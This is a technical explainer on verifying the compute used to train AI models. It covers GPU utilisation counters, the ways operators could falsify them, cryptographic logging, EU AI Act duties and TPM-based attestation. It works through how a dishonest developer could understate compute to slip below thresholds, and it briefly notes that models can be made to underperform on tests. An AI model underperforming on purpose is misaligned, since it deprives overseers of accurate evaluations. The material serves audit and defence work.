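# Tamper-evident logging and attestation of compute measurements reported by host software

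## Compute readings and the software that reports them

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. The total arithmetic they do is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format computers use for fractions. Regulators care about training compute because it roughly tracks how capable a model will be and because developers can estimate it in advance. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

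Auditors and regulators rarely observe a computation directly. Instead, they receive a number that software collected on machines someone else controls. A *compute reading* is any such number that describes computing done, such as GPU utilisation, the hours a chip ran, the energy it drew, or a count of floating-point operations. The *host* is the server to which the chips are attached, including its operating system and drivers. The *operator* is whoever controls the host, which in an audit is usually the developer or its cloud provider. The *verifier* is the outside party that must decide whether to believe a reading.

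Proposals for giving a verifier reason to trust the reports use four broad approaches: cross-check the reports against other records, use security hardware to attest to the software on the host, keep readings in a tamper-evident log, or take readings from outside the machine. The value of each approach depends on where a reading comes from and who could have interfered with it before it reached the verifier.

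### Two formulas for training compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out two ways of arriving at the total. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate of each chip × utilisation × time

The peak rate follows from the chip's design. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculate it for NVIDIA's H100 GPU by multiplying 132 processor blocks by 4,096 operations per block per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 989 trillion operations per second, or close to 10^15. Real training runs fall well short of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erben and colleagues put utilisation, the fraction of the peak that a run achieves, at 20% to 60% for language models.

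The other formula starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. Passing one token forwards through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more, for a total of six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The formula leaves out some of the work on long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

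Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation for 60 days, which is 5,184,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the report falsely gave the utilisation as 18% but was otherwise truthful, the total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24, below a threshold of 10^25. The 18% figure would not look absurd on its own. Among 608 real training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, those on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%, and those on 1,536 GPUs averaged 12.4%.

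The change shows up in a comparison with the model formula. If the developer trained a model of 200 billion parameters on 17.3 trillion tokens, then 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.73 × 10^13) again gives about 2.1 × 10^25, and the two totals now differ by a factor of 2.2. That gap is weak grounds for an accusation, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. They would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The developer also supplies the parameter and token counts, and one who was careful about lying would falsify those too.

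Some of the honest disagreement between compute figures comes from recomputation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. A hardware counter includes the repeated calculations, but the model formula does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers leave recomputation out of their reported figures, while Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such exclusions open loopholes and that everything the hardware does should count.

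Training software often calculates utilisation by working out from the model's architecture how many operations the run should have needed, then dividing by the number the chips could have done at peak in the same time. When that percentage is put into the hardware formula, the chips, the peak rate and the time cancel, leaving the architecture-based count again. A verifier who compares the two totals is then comparing a number with itself. The comparison is a meaningful check only if the utilisation is measured on the chips.

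### From the sensor to the report

A utilisation reading that does come from the chips passes through at least six stages before a verifier sees it.

| Stage | What happens there | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Counter or sensor on the GPU | Circuits count busy clock cycles or sense electrical power | The operator, by changing the work or the clock speed; anyone able to tamper with the board |
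| Firmware (the GPU's built-in software) | Turns raw counts into values that the host can request | NVIDIA, which writes and signs it; anyone who gets round the signature check |
| Driver | Passes those values to programs on the host | Anyone with administrator rights on the host |
| Monitoring agent | Asks for values at intervals, labels them and sends them on | Anyone with administrator rights on the host or control of the agent |
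| Database | Stores the readings, often for months | The database's administrators, at any later date |
| Report | Reduces the readings to a few averages and totals | Whoever writes it |

The most important counter for training records the number of cycles in which the GPU's tensor cores, its matrix-multiplying units, are active. Pedersen and colleagues estimate the fraction of peak performance by dividing that number by the total cycles elapsed, then multiplying by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. In controlled tests on an H100 and a newer NVIDIA system, the estimate was typically within one to three percentage points of the true figure. These tests measured accuracy on honest machines and did not cover operators who try to falsify the reading.

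NVIDIA's two common monitoring agents measure utilisation differently. For the simpler one, nvidia-smi, NVIDIA defines it as the share of a short sampling period in which at least one program was running on the GPU. A program that keeps a fifth of the chip busy all day therefore shows as 100%. The other agent, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), can read the hardware counters, by default once a second. It would report the activity of the processor blocks for the same program as 20%, based on the definition in NVIDIA's *Profiling*. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, monitored 208 H100s in normal use for four weeks and found that counter-based utilisation tracked power consumption more closely than nvidia-smi's did. The hardware formula needs the fraction of peak arithmetic throughput, so neither the 100% nor the 20% figure can be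 used in it.

On the A100 and H100, nvidia-smi sampled power during only a quarter of the running time, according to *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), so an energy total built from those samples can be well off. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) still cites that limit. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) instead uses the GPU's cumulative energy counter, subtracting an earlier value from a later one. According to NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, that counter covers only the period since the driver was last reloaded, so an administrator can restart the count by reloading the driver.

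*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. The paper takes this as a premise and does not test it, but NVIDIA's own documentation is enough to show that an operator can interfere at the software stages. Reading the counters requires administrator rights, and an administrator can pause their collection, after which DCGM returns blank values. DCGM also has a test feature, off by default, that lets whoever controls the monitoring service change the values that other monitoring software then reads. NVIDIA's *Error Injection* warns customers to enable it only on isolated test machines. None of this is a flaw, since NVIDIA built these tools for operators who want to monitor their own machines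 and have no reason to falsify the readings.

Readings go from the agent to a database. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, part of the manual for a cluster-management toolkit, describes a typical arrangement that collects readings from each machine every ten seconds. The report then condenses these readings drastically. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, which makes individual logs unwieldy, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider accepting averages. A false utilisation figure in the condensed report may be a single cell in a spreadsheet.

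Some operators can also send a copy of their readings to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA now sells Fleet Intelligence, a service that streams the readings there through an agent on the host. Before its release, NVIDIA described the service as opt-in and installed by the customer. An intruder who later edits the operator's database cannot reach NVIDIA's copy, but the agent would still send any false values that arise on the host.

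### Four adversaries

Whether a safeguard works depends on whom it has to work against, and four cases cover most of the ground.

The *late intruder* breaks in after uncompromised software has taken and stored the readings. This attacker may be able to use stolen credentials to rewrite or delete last month's records, but can't retroactively tamper with the sensors that produced them.

The *early intruder* has full control of the host's software before the first reading, so it can put false values in the record from the start. The operator is still honest, so the verifier can rely on purchase records, staff and physical access to the machines, at least once someone notices the intrusion.

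The *software-only operator* is dishonest and controls all the software, but has no physical access to the hardware. A developer that rents whole servers in another company's data centre is roughly in this position. It has all the early intruder's technical powers, as well as legitimate authority to decide which agent to install, which machines to monitor and what work they do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a paper on checking declared computing with a power meter, assumes an opponent with similarly broad control, who sets the workload, the number formats, the clock speeds and the machine's idle states. Casper and colleagues expect developers to have a strong incentive towards "creative compliance" where rules depend on a compute threshold and the accounting is loose.

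The *hands-on operator* is dishonest, controls the software and has physical access to the machines, with enough time and privacy to open them, probe them or swap parts. A developer with its own data centre is the obvious example. This is the hardest opponent to defend against, and is close to the worst case that Monfared and colleagues consider, in which the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU.

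### Some tools from cryptography

Most defences against these adversaries use a few standard tools. One is the *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and with a sound hash function there is no known practical way to find two files that share one. Changing one reading from 40% to 18% in a log of a million lines gives a completely different digest. A verifier can detect the change this way only if they have the digest from before it was made, because anyone who can edit the file can also compute a new digest.

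A *message authentication code* closes that gap with a secret key. It is a short tag computed from the message and the key, and nobody without the key can produce it. The writer and the checker must share the key, so either of them could have made the tag. A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys instead. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check signatures but not to forge them. The holder of the private key can still sign anything, including a false reading.

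To make a *commitment*, someone publishes a digest of the content now and reveals the content later, so they can't change it in between. If the content is easy to guess, such as a percentage, they add a long random string before hashing so that nobody can find it by trying every possible value. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses digests in a similar way. Its certificate contains digests of the source code, the configuration, a summary of timing data from a remote GPU and the archived raw data. A verifier can recompute the paper's claim from the summary without a GPU. The digests fix what the experimenter handed over, but they don't show whether the timings were measured or invented.

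A *nonce* is a random number that the verifier sends with a request and that the host must include in its signed reply. Without one, a dishonest host could resend an old, accurate reply.

All of these rest on mathematical problems that nobody has solved yet, but someone could. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. A compute log may need to remain trustworthy for years after the training run, so the choice of signature scheme deserves more care than it usually gets.

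### Four questions about a reading

Faced with "utilisation: 18%", a verifier needs answers to four separate questions, and a good answer to one says little about the others.

Digests, signatures and copies held elsewhere help a verifier determine whether a reading was altered after it was recorded. This is the only question the verifier needs to ask about an intruder who arrives after honest readings have been recorded.

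A signature on a compute reading shows which key signed it, but not which software used the key. That software could be NVIDIA's agent or a modified copy that halves every value. Telling them apart requires evidence about the code that was running on the host at the time.

A reading can be unaltered, carry a valid signature from the expected software and still be wrong, even if no one has been dishonest. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 288-GPU job in which the training software reported 54.27% utilisation while the hardware counters indicated 25.58%. The software's formula assumed that parts of the model worked on data 2,048 numbers wide, but the model had first compressed the data to 512.

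A log can omit whole machines, weeks or training runs even if every reading in it is sound. Such gaps are common even when nobody is hiding anything. When NVIDIA reviewed its own clusters, about 80% of the GPU-hours had no utilisation figure from the training software, because most teams had not yet connected their jobs to the reporting tool.

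## Checking reports against documents and other records

Current law treats a reported compute figure much like an income tax return. The developer calculates the figure, keeps records that explain it and risks a fine if it is false. On this view, the verifier does not need access to the machines, because a false figure would also have to be consistent with the electricity bills, the cloud invoices and the finished model's capabilities.

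The reasons for working this way are mostly practical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that sophisticated on-chip checks would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware, so any gradual approach has to start with something else, such as self-reporting or cryptographic audit trails. Developers already have the numbers because, as Erben and colleagues point out, large training runs cost so much that any major developer keeps careful accounts of its compute spending and efficiency. The hardware formula also reveals little sensitive information, since average utilisation is less sensitive than a model's architecture or the size of its training data, which developers may regard as trade secrets.

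The purpose of a compute threshold also lowers the standard of proof. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes a threshold as a filter that should trigger further scrutiny. A filter can tolerate some error if regulators have another way to identify the models it misses. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, whatever its compute. Even so, the UN board considers that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

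### What the law requires

A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when the developer learns that it will, and the notice must contain "the information necessary to demonstrate" this. The figure in the notice may therefore be a forecast made before any compute has been measured. No developer has to demonstrate that a model is below the threshold, so one that understates its compute as below 10^25 FLOP sends no notice.

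Article 53 partly fills that gap. It requires developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A false figure below the threshold therefore lets the developer of an open model avoid both the notice and the documentation that might have exposed the falsehood, although the Commission can still request information.

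The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these duties let developers estimate compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. None of these EU texts requires a tamper-evident log or attestation, meaning a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running. They also contain no instruction to preserve the raw readings.

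American state laws rely less on the compute figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it does not require developers to report the total or to use tamper-evident logs or attestation. It mainly requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who had to vouch for a compute figure would have good reason to ask for tamper-evident logs.

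Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitment carries out a voluntary accord with the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the accord's terms. The auditor is to assess whether a company's controls on its models work. Those controls concern capabilities and alignment, including whether models break into other systems, but do not cover compute accounting. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

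### Comparing one figure with another

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute using both the hardware formula and the model formula, so that a regulator can compare the results. The Commission's guidelines ask for only one, though the Commission has the power to request the inputs for the other. Among 23 models with enough published detail for both calculations, the two results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4.

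Because of that ordinary disagreement, the comparison can detect only large misstatements. A developer that understated its compute by a factor of three would be far outside the Commission's 30% margin but well short of the tenfold gap that the study would treat as evidence of non-compliance.

The study makes this worse by proposing to combine the two estimates *a* and *b* using their harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which always lies closer to the smaller one. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose true total is 2.1 × 10^25, reports the model formula honestly but gives the utilisation as 12.5% instead of 40%. The hardware formula then yields 6.5 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by a factor of only 3.2, and their harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Utilisation of 12.5% is also close to the averages that Pedersen and colleagues found for some large groups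 of real jobs.

Developers and regulators can also disagree about which operations legally count as training compute. The Commission counts the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer later discarded. It excludes model evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, exploratory research and recomputation. A hardware counter cannot separate these categories. If the logs record 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the developer attributes 40% of them to excluded work, the reportable total falls to 9 × 10^24. A regulator who doubts the 40% has to check what individual jobs were for, which utilisation figures do not show.

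Energy records could supply another estimate of compute. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating the hours of chip use from the electricity consumed in training, then calculating compute from those hours. This is useful only if the energy figure came from a meter or a bill. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency* explains that a developer who does not know a model's energy consumption may base the figure on the computational resources used, so comparing that figure with the compute report would be circular. Even a genuine electricity bill mainly tests the number of chips and the hours they ran, and the developer in the example above reported both truthfully.

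A regulator can also check the declared compute against the model's abilities. Language models tend to improve predictably with more training compute, so a model that does unusually well for its declared total deserves a closer look. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for spot checks, and it needs no confidential data. But better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, and developers can make a model underperform on tests. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could innocently explain many outliers, because the Commission does not count the compute that trained the stronger model. A twofold or threefold discrepancy would be hard to detect this way.

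### Averages and consistent lies

Erben and colleagues prefer averages to per-GPU logs, partly because hardware fails often. They also value simplicity and confidentiality, and a regulator can check totals for each phase of training without learning much about the developer's methods. Averaging loses little accuracy when the developer is honest. During the training of Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, but the failures reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

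If a developer submits only an average, a regulator cannot trace it back to the readings behind it. The same study lists utilisation logs for the whole run among the core requirements for checking a hardware-based estimate, so the developer would still need to keep them. When a regulator later asks for those logs, it receives whatever is in the developer's database on that day, which may differ from what was recorded during the run.

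Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator can only check the developer's statements against one another. To verify them directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. In the running example, a developer who has already reported utilisation as 18% needs to change only one more number. If it reports 7.8 trillion training tokens instead of 17.3 trillion, the model formula gives 9.4 × 10^24 and the hardware formula gives 9.3 × 10^24. The two estimates then agree more closely than most pairs from honest developers, even though the report still gives the true chip count, running time and parameter count.

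Besides requesting documents, the Commission can evaluate models directly, and it has adopted an implementing regulation that governs those evaluations and the role of independent experts in them. According to the law firm CMS, the draft regulation would have allowed the Commission to demand access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. With the weights, it could count the parameters, which are one input to the model formula. However, the weights do not include a count of the tokens used in training, and a right to evaluate a finished model does not amount to a right to inspect the machines that trained it.

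### Cloud providers as witnesses

When developers rent chips, the cloud provider holds records of their use. Providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure already collect data on customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues suggest that this data could be used to recognise training runs and estimate how large they could have been. A customer who has tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for weeks is probably training a large model. To estimate the size of the run, the provider can multiply the peak rate of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or use data on traffic within and between the chips for a more precise estimate. Both methods give an upper bound, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

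An upper bound can still narrow a dispute considerably. An invoice for 10,000 chips over 60 days corresponds to at most 5.2 × 10^25 operations. If the customer spent the whole rental on one training run, the run stayed below 10^25 operations only if utilisation averaged less than about 19%. Because the invoice confirms the number of chips and the hours, the regulator can concentrate on utilisation. The invoice also remains reliable if an intruder is in the developer's systems or a dishonest customer controls all the software on rented servers, because neither can edit the cloud provider's accounts.

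Getting these records is mainly a legal problem. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators authority over cloud providers' data. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud provider for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. The UN board describes a stricter scheme in which developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would verify the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. Both schemes are weaker if a developer splits a training run between several providers, because no provider sees the whole run.

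Both schemes also assume that the cloud provider and the developer are different companies, but Google sells cloud computing and trains its own Gemini models, and Meta and xAI train on their own clusters. Erben and colleagues concede that cloud records may be worth less when the two businesses are closely integrated or belong to the same company. Apart from the question of who can edit the records, an ordinary invoice is good evidence because the customer and the provider have opposing interests. The customer will dispute an overcharge, and the provider will not forget to bill for 10,000 chips. Within a single company, nobody loses money when an entry moves chip-hours from a training run to "research", so nobody has that reason to dispute it.

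In that case, the chip manufacturer still has records of what it sold, and the electricity supplier has records of what the site consumed. These records cover the whole company or site, so they reveal little about a particular model. Meta announced the purchase of 350,000 H100 GPUs in 2024. A run on 10,000 of them would occupy less than 3% of that fleet, and its electricity use could easily be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in the company's total. Developers of this kind have no invoice, the first of the two outside views, so the hours attributed to each model depend on the company's own records.

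### Whistleblowers and fines

Employees can expose a lie that is consistent across all the documents. If a company told the regulator that a training run used 8 trillion tokens when it used 17 trillion, many of the engineers on the run would know the true figure. Fewer of them would see what the company reported, so only a handful of people may notice the discrepancy. The AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff of both developers and cloud providers, with the option of reporting anonymously.

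Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches, including giving it incorrect or misleading information. It has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the company puts its chance of being caught at one in fifty, the expected fine is at most €12 million, which may be less than it would gain by staying under the threshold.

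## Attestation with a trusted platform module

Every record in a paper audit comes from a person or company that could have falsified it. Attestation adds a signed statement from a chip about which software the host loaded. A verifier can use it to check that the monitoring agent that reported 18% utilisation, for example, was the one both sides had agreed on.

The statement must cover the whole host, because a genuine agent will pass on false values if someone has modified the driver or the kernel (the core of the operating system) beneath it. A *trusted platform module* (TPM), which is either a separate chip or a protected part of the processor, makes the statement. It stores and signs *software measurements*, which are digests of programs or settings taken before they are used.

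The TPM standards, written by an industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group, are designed to report tampering rather than prevent it. Under the group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a machine "may enter any state possible", including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. This suits an audit well, because a regulator has no reason to forbid a developer from changing its own software but does need to know when the software behind a compute report has changed.

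*Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) showed that Linux could measure everything from the firmware up to applications without a new kind of processor or operating system, using only an independent trusted component such as a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group now makes the case for attestation in AI data centres too. Cloud customers increasingly expect continuous, remote proof that the machines they rent are genuine and correctly configured, according to its article *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The article adds that attestation has no effect on security unless something depends on the result. In a compute audit, the regulator's acceptance of the report could depend on it.

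### Keys, registers and counters

A TPM keeps its memory and keys separate from the host, whose software can access them only through a fixed set of commands. An administrator can have the TPM record or sign something, but can't read its private keys.

The chip's identity comes from its *endorsement key*, a key pair derived from a secret random number inside the TPM. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the public key to show that the matching private key belongs to a genuine TPM. Without the certificate, the key would look like one that ordinary software had generated.

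The endorsement key normally only decrypts. A separate *attestation key* signs statements about the host, and anyone with permission to create keys on a TPM can make one. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the attestation key is in the same chip as the certified endorsement key. A certification service, or the verifier itself, can get that evidence as follows:

1. The operator sends the endorsement certificate and the public half of the new attestation key.
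2. The service encrypts a random challenge that only the endorsement key can unlock, and ties it to the identifier of the attestation key.
3. The TPM decrypts the challenge, but releases it only if that attestation key is present in the same TPM.
4. The operator returns the challenge, and the service issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The attestation key would be worthless if the host could use it to sign a forged statement. To prevent this, the TPM starts each statement it generates with a fixed marker and does not use the attestation key to sign data from outside the TPM that begins with that marker.

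The Trusted Computing Group encourages using separate attestation keys partly for privacy, since a single permanent identity would make it easy to track a machine across services. An auditor of compute, however, wants each machine to have a permanent identity in order to count the hosts.

The endorsement certificate identifies a TPM but not the server it is installed in. A dishonest operator could use an unmodified server to respond to attestation requests meant for the one doing the training. A *platform certificate*, in which the server's manufacturer certifies that a particular TPM is attached to a particular machine, helps prevent this. The verifier can then require a separate attestation from every server on an inventory.

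Software measurements go into *platform configuration registers* (PCRs). Software can extend a PCR with a new digest but can't set it to a value of its choice. A TPM also has monotonic counters, which only go up, and some permanent memory. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), that memory can also work like a PCR. Memory used this way can keep its contents through a reboot, unlike an ordinary PCR.

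*Sealing* encrypts data so that the TPM will decrypt it only while chosen PCRs hold particular values. Microsoft's BitLocker protects disk-encryption keys this way (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025, *Not Discrete Enough*). The TPM can also put this kind of condition on the use of a signing key that never leaves it, which is more useful for compute readings.

A *discrete* TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, while a *firmware* TPM runs inside the main processor in a mode that other software can't enter. Discrete chips can be manufactured to resist physical probing, and an operator with several types of processor can use the same TPM in every server. However, they communicate with the processor over exposed wires. An attacker can read or change those signals with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a chip and its socket. Werling and colleagues favour firmware TPMs because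 they needed only brief physical access to reset discrete ones and replay approved digests. The choice matters most if the verifier is worried that the operator will physically tamper with the server.

A TPM also runs its own firmware. Until a specification update in early 2025, administrators could only assume that this firmware was the expected version, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025). The group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) describes a newer update that adds post-quantum algorithms for endorsement and attestation keys. TPMs built to the 2019 edition of the specification use RSA or elliptic curves instead.

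### Measured boot, step by step

In a *measured boot*, each piece of software hashes the next one and records the digest in the TPM before handing over control. On a typical server, the sequence runs as follows:

1. When the machine resets, the PCRs return to known starting values, usually zero. The processor runs a small first piece of code, called the core root of trust for measurement.
2. That code hashes the rest of the firmware, extends the digest into a PCR and adds an entry to the *event log*, an ordinary list that says what the host measured and in which register the digest went.
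3. The firmware does the same for its settings, for code on add-in cards and for the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system.
4. The boot loader measures the kernel and the files that load with it, then starts them.

Different boot stages use different registers, so a change in one stage can leave the values for the others unchanged. *PCR Boot Events*, part of the manual for the networking program strongSwan, shows an older layout in which PCR 0 covers the firmware, PCR 4 the boot loader, and PCRs 8 to 15 the operating system.

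The rule for extending a register is:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

Here *m* is the new software measurement, || joins two values end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. One short register can commit to any number of events this way. It also commits to their order, because measuring A then B gives a different result from measuring B then A.

Once malicious software is running, it can falsify almost anything on the host, but the software that loaded it has already recorded the malicious software's digest in the register. Restoring the register's previous value would require a reset, which also erases the approved digests.

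As a simplified example, suppose digests have three digits and a toy hash function H joins the old register value and the new digest into a six-digit number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. The approved system image, which contains the kernel and the monitoring agent, has the digest 778. An image with an agent that reports false measurements has the digest 120.

| Boot event | Approved digest | Register afterwards | Digest on the modified host | Register afterwards |
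|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | none | 000 | none | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 305 | 544 | 305 | 544 |
| System image | 778 | 416 | 120 | 755 |

For the boot loader, the joined number is 412305, which leaves a remainder of 544. The approved image then gives 544778, with a remainder of 416, while the modified image gives 544120, with a remainder of 755.

To check a host, the verifier sends a nonce. The TPM returns a *quote*, the PCR values and the nonce signed with the attestation key. The operator supplies the event log separately. After checking the signature, the certificate and the nonce, the verifier replays the log by starting from zero and applying the rule to each digest in turn. The result should match the register value in the quote. The verifier then compares each digest with a *reference value*, the known-good digest for that piece of software.

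If the operator runs the modified image and submits an accurate log, replaying the log gives 755, which matches the quote. The verifier still rejects the host because the log contains 120, which is not a reference value. If the operator changes 120 to 778 in the log, every entry matches a reference value, but the replay gives 416, which does not match the 755 in the quote.

With the toy function, the operator could repair the register by extending it with 145, because 755145 leaves a remainder of 416. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value. The event log itself therefore needs no protection, because verifiers use the PCRs to validate it, as the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) explains.

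A quote also includes a count of the TPM's resets. If two quotes taken a day apart show the same count, the operator did not reboot the host between them to run something else.

### The first code in the chain

No earlier software can check the code that makes the first measurement. The consortium calls such a component a *root of trust*, which a verifier has to trust because its "misbehavior is not detectable". If this code runs modified firmware but records the digest of the approved version, the verifier cannot rely on any later measurement.

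Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues (2019) built *BootKeeper*, a tool that analyses a firmware image before installation, because some manufacturers had not followed the specifications and had left parts of the firmware unmeasured. It checks that the hash function is implemented correctly, that its result reaches the TPM unchanged and that the measurements cover all the code that could run. An auditor could reuse one analysis for every server with the same firmware, so the work need not grow with the size of the cluster. Some Intel and HP machines instead use hardware to protect the first code that runs.

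The chain described so far has a *static* root of trust. It can start only at a reset, so it includes the firmware and boot loader. With a *dynamic* root of trust, the processor starts a new chain without a reboot. It protects a region of memory, measures the code there and runs that code from a known state. The new chain leaves out much of the software that ran earlier, so a verifier has fewer reference values to maintain, but the processor and system software must support the feature.

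### Programs that load after boot

A monitoring agent is usually an ordinary program that starts well after the kernel. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which grew out of work by Sailer and colleagues, adds such programs to the chain. Before a program runs, the kernel hashes its file, appends the digest to a list and extends a PCR with that digest.

*Design of an Integrity Measurement Architecture*, a chapter of their paper, describes the exchange with a verifier. The host gets a signed register value from the TPM and the measurement list from the kernel, then sends both to the verifier, which replays the list as it would a boot log. In a test on a web server, the system detected rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The researchers also found the number of measurements and the effect on performance acceptable.

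Programs often start in a different order from one boot to the next, so the IMA register's final value is hard to predict even on an honest host. The verifier can handle this by looking up each digest in the list individually. Sealing is harder because it depends only on the register's value. A key sealed to the IMA register could become unusable just because two harmless programs started in the opposite order.

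A policy file determines which files the kernel measures. For example, the sample policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* skips several of Linux's virtual file systems. For a compute audit, the policy should cover the agent's settings as well as its code, since a changed settings file could make an unmodified agent report on only half the GPUs. IMA measures files only as they load, so it can miss later changes to a program in memory.

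### Keylime and the upkeep of reference values

Keylime is an open-source attestation system for Linux. Its agent, which is separate from any compute-monitoring agent, runs on each host and sends the boot log, the IMA list and the TPM's evidence to a verifier on another machine. According to SUSE, a registrar enrols new hosts, and an administrator manages the system through a command-line tool. The verifier periodically checks each host against a list of known-good digests and can trigger a script when one fails. Companies can use Keylime to monitor their own machines. In an audit, the auditor would have to run the verifier or at least receive the raw evidence, because otherwise the developer would be reporting the results of its own checks.

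The cryptography runs automatically, but someone has to keep the reference values current. According to Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation*, any change to the system, including a routine kernel update, alters the boot process and makes attestation fail until an administrator updates the policy. At eight GPUs per host, the 10,000 GPUs in the running example would need 1,250 hosts, and checking each host hourly for 60 days would take 1.8 million checks. If one check in a thousand failed for a harmless reason, the auditor would have 1,800 failures to explain.

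False failures are expensive for the operator too. The Trusted Computing Group points out that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that large AI supercomputers have almost no spare capacity. The operator will therefore want permission to ignore some failures, and the auditor will have to decide which ones.

The source of reference values matters as much as their freshness. Manufacturers can supply signed lists for their firmware. For other software, Keylime has a tool that builds a policy from a file system, a package repository or an existing IMA list. An auditor should be wary of building a policy from the developer's running machines, because the policy would allow whatever was on them at the time, including an agent that misreports.

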